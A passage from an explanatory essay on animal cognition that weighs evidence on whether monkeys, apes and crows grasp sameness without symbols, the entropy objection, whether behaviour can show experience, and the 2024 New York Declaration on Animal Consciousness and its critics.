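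Macaques learned to choose a circle for matching pairs and a triangle for non-matching ones, even with new objects, but still failed to match one pair with another, so tokens are not enough for every species. They are not always necessary either. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden mention brief reports of chimpanzees that may have learned the task without symbols after thousands of trials. They also report that toddlers aged 18 to 24 months improved just as much after playing with the tokens as after learning what they stood for.

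Baboons provide a clearer counterexample. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* describes how Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson gave the task to 29 baboons, using shapes on a touchscreen. None had learned symbols for "same" and "different", but six learned to match the relations after many thousands of trials. Symbol-trained chimpanzees have passed in as few as 32 trials, according to Christie and Gentner (2014). Some of that gap may reflect the difference between apes and monkeys, but we would also expect a gap if symbols made relations easier to use but were not necessary for grasping them.

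Anna Smirnova and her colleagues reported in 2015 that two hooded crows could match pairs of shapes by the relation between them without training on that task. The crows had learned only to match cards by colour, shape or number of items. When first shown pairs, they chose the one with the same relation as the sample more than three quarters of the time. The earlier training may have taught them to look for whatever two cards had in common, but it did not give them a symbol for sameness.

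### Do animals understand relations or only variety?

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that an animal could pass such tests without comparing relations at all. It might only register how varied each display is. One measure of variety is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the proportion of items of each kind. Two shoes are all of one kind, so *p* = 1 and the entropy *H* is 0. An eraser and a padlock are of different kinds, so *p* = 0.5 for each and *H* = 1. Two apples also have an entropy of 0, so an animal could choose them because they are as uniform as the shoes, much as it might choose the brighter of two lamps.

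Penn and his colleagues accept that animals perceive many relations, such as one thing being larger than another, but deny that animals can understand relations that depend on the roles things play rather than on how they look. For example, a key is to a lock as a tin opener is to a tin, though the two tools look and work differently.

Premack and his colleagues reported in 1981 that Sarah could complete analogies like that one, which entropy can't explain. But she was a single animal with years of symbol training, so her results don't show what apes can do without symbols. The infant chimpanzees raise a different problem for the entropy explanation, because they could tell uniform pairs from varied ones but failed to match them. Noticing variety is therefore not enough to pass. Penn and his colleagues could answer that the infants noticed the variety but never learned that it mattered.

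The experiments with baboons and crows therefore show that animals can sort things by sameness without a symbol for it. By a modest standard, an animal that can do this has the concept of sameness, but nobody has shown that these animals can reason about sameness as adult humans do.

Penn and his colleagues could be right about animals even if language does not make the difference. They doubt that it does, partly because some people with severe aphasia still reason well. Gentner and Stella Christie replied that relational language supports this kind of thinking in both people and apes.

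### Can behaviour show experience?

In a commentary, Hampton distinguishes "inclusivists", who infer consciousness when an animal behaves as conscious people do, from "agnostics", who want to know why the behaviour requires consciousness. For example, we can explain why a cockroach runs from an approaching shoe by how its nerves detect the shoe and move its legs, without supposing that it is afraid.

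No experiment can completely answer the agnostic, because someone can always imagine a creature that behaves the same way and feels nothing. But that is true of other people too, and we don't conclude that they feel nothing. A result can make experience more probable without proving it, if it is more likely in a creature that has experiences than in one that doesn't. The cockroach's escape is very weak evidence, because simple machines can also avoid obstacles. The damaged monkeys provide stronger evidence, because similar damage causes similar failures in people who say they have lost part of their visual experience. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (2020) similarly says that this research offers initial indications but no definitive proof.

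The agnostic's objection doesn't help those who say that experience requires language, because behaviour that can't show whether a monkey sees anything can't show that it sees nothing. Macphail needed a positive reason to think that animals feel no pain, and none of these experiments provides one.

Jaynes could accept every result about perception, since he never denied that animals perceive. He might also say that Hampton's monkeys react to a weak memory much as the man under the tree, in his own example, reacts to the trunk behind him. An animal would challenge his view only by doing something like reminiscing or imagining its own future. Mathias and Helena Osvath reported in 2008 that two chimpanzees and an orangutan passed up a piece of fruit for a tool they could not use until about an hour later, when it would get them a fruit drink. The apes may have pictured themselves drinking, or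 they may simply have come to value the tool, and nobody has found a way to tell which.

### The New York Declaration

Many researchers think the evidence is already good enough to act on. On 19 April 2024, a group of them issued the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* at a conference at New York University. The declaration states that there is "strong scientific support for attributions of conscious experience" to non-human mammals and to birds, and at least "a realistic possibility" of such experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It adds that where there is such a possibility, "it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting that animal".

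The Declaration concerns phenomenal consciousness, and anyone who accepts its first claim must reject the idea that experience requires language. It doesn't say that any animal introspects. It is also more cautious about some animals than others. Someone can accept a realistic possibility that a bee feels something and still think that it probably doesn't.

Kristin Andrews, one of the philosophers behind the Declaration, explains on her website that 39 scholars worked on the text and chose a declaration because a review paper would have represented only its authors' views. But the organisers invited people to sign if they agreed, so the signatures show that many experts hold this view, but not what proportion do. The Hill's *It’s ‘irresponsible’ to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports that scientists at the launch argued, sometimes heatedly, about whether to release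 such a statement.

One critic, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, wrote *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* after the number of signatories had grown from about 280 to 480. In it, he called the Declaration a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. His worry is reasonable if people take the signatures as proof that the science is settled. It applies less to the third claim, because people often have to take precautions before they know whether a danger is real.

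Kimmela's *A New Declaration on Animal Consciousness* criticizes many of the signatories for still carrying out or promoting research on captive animals. Cowey and Stoerig's experiment is an awkward example because it required removing monkeys' visual cortex, and the more convincing its evidence that monkeys have experiences, the harder it is to justify repeating it.
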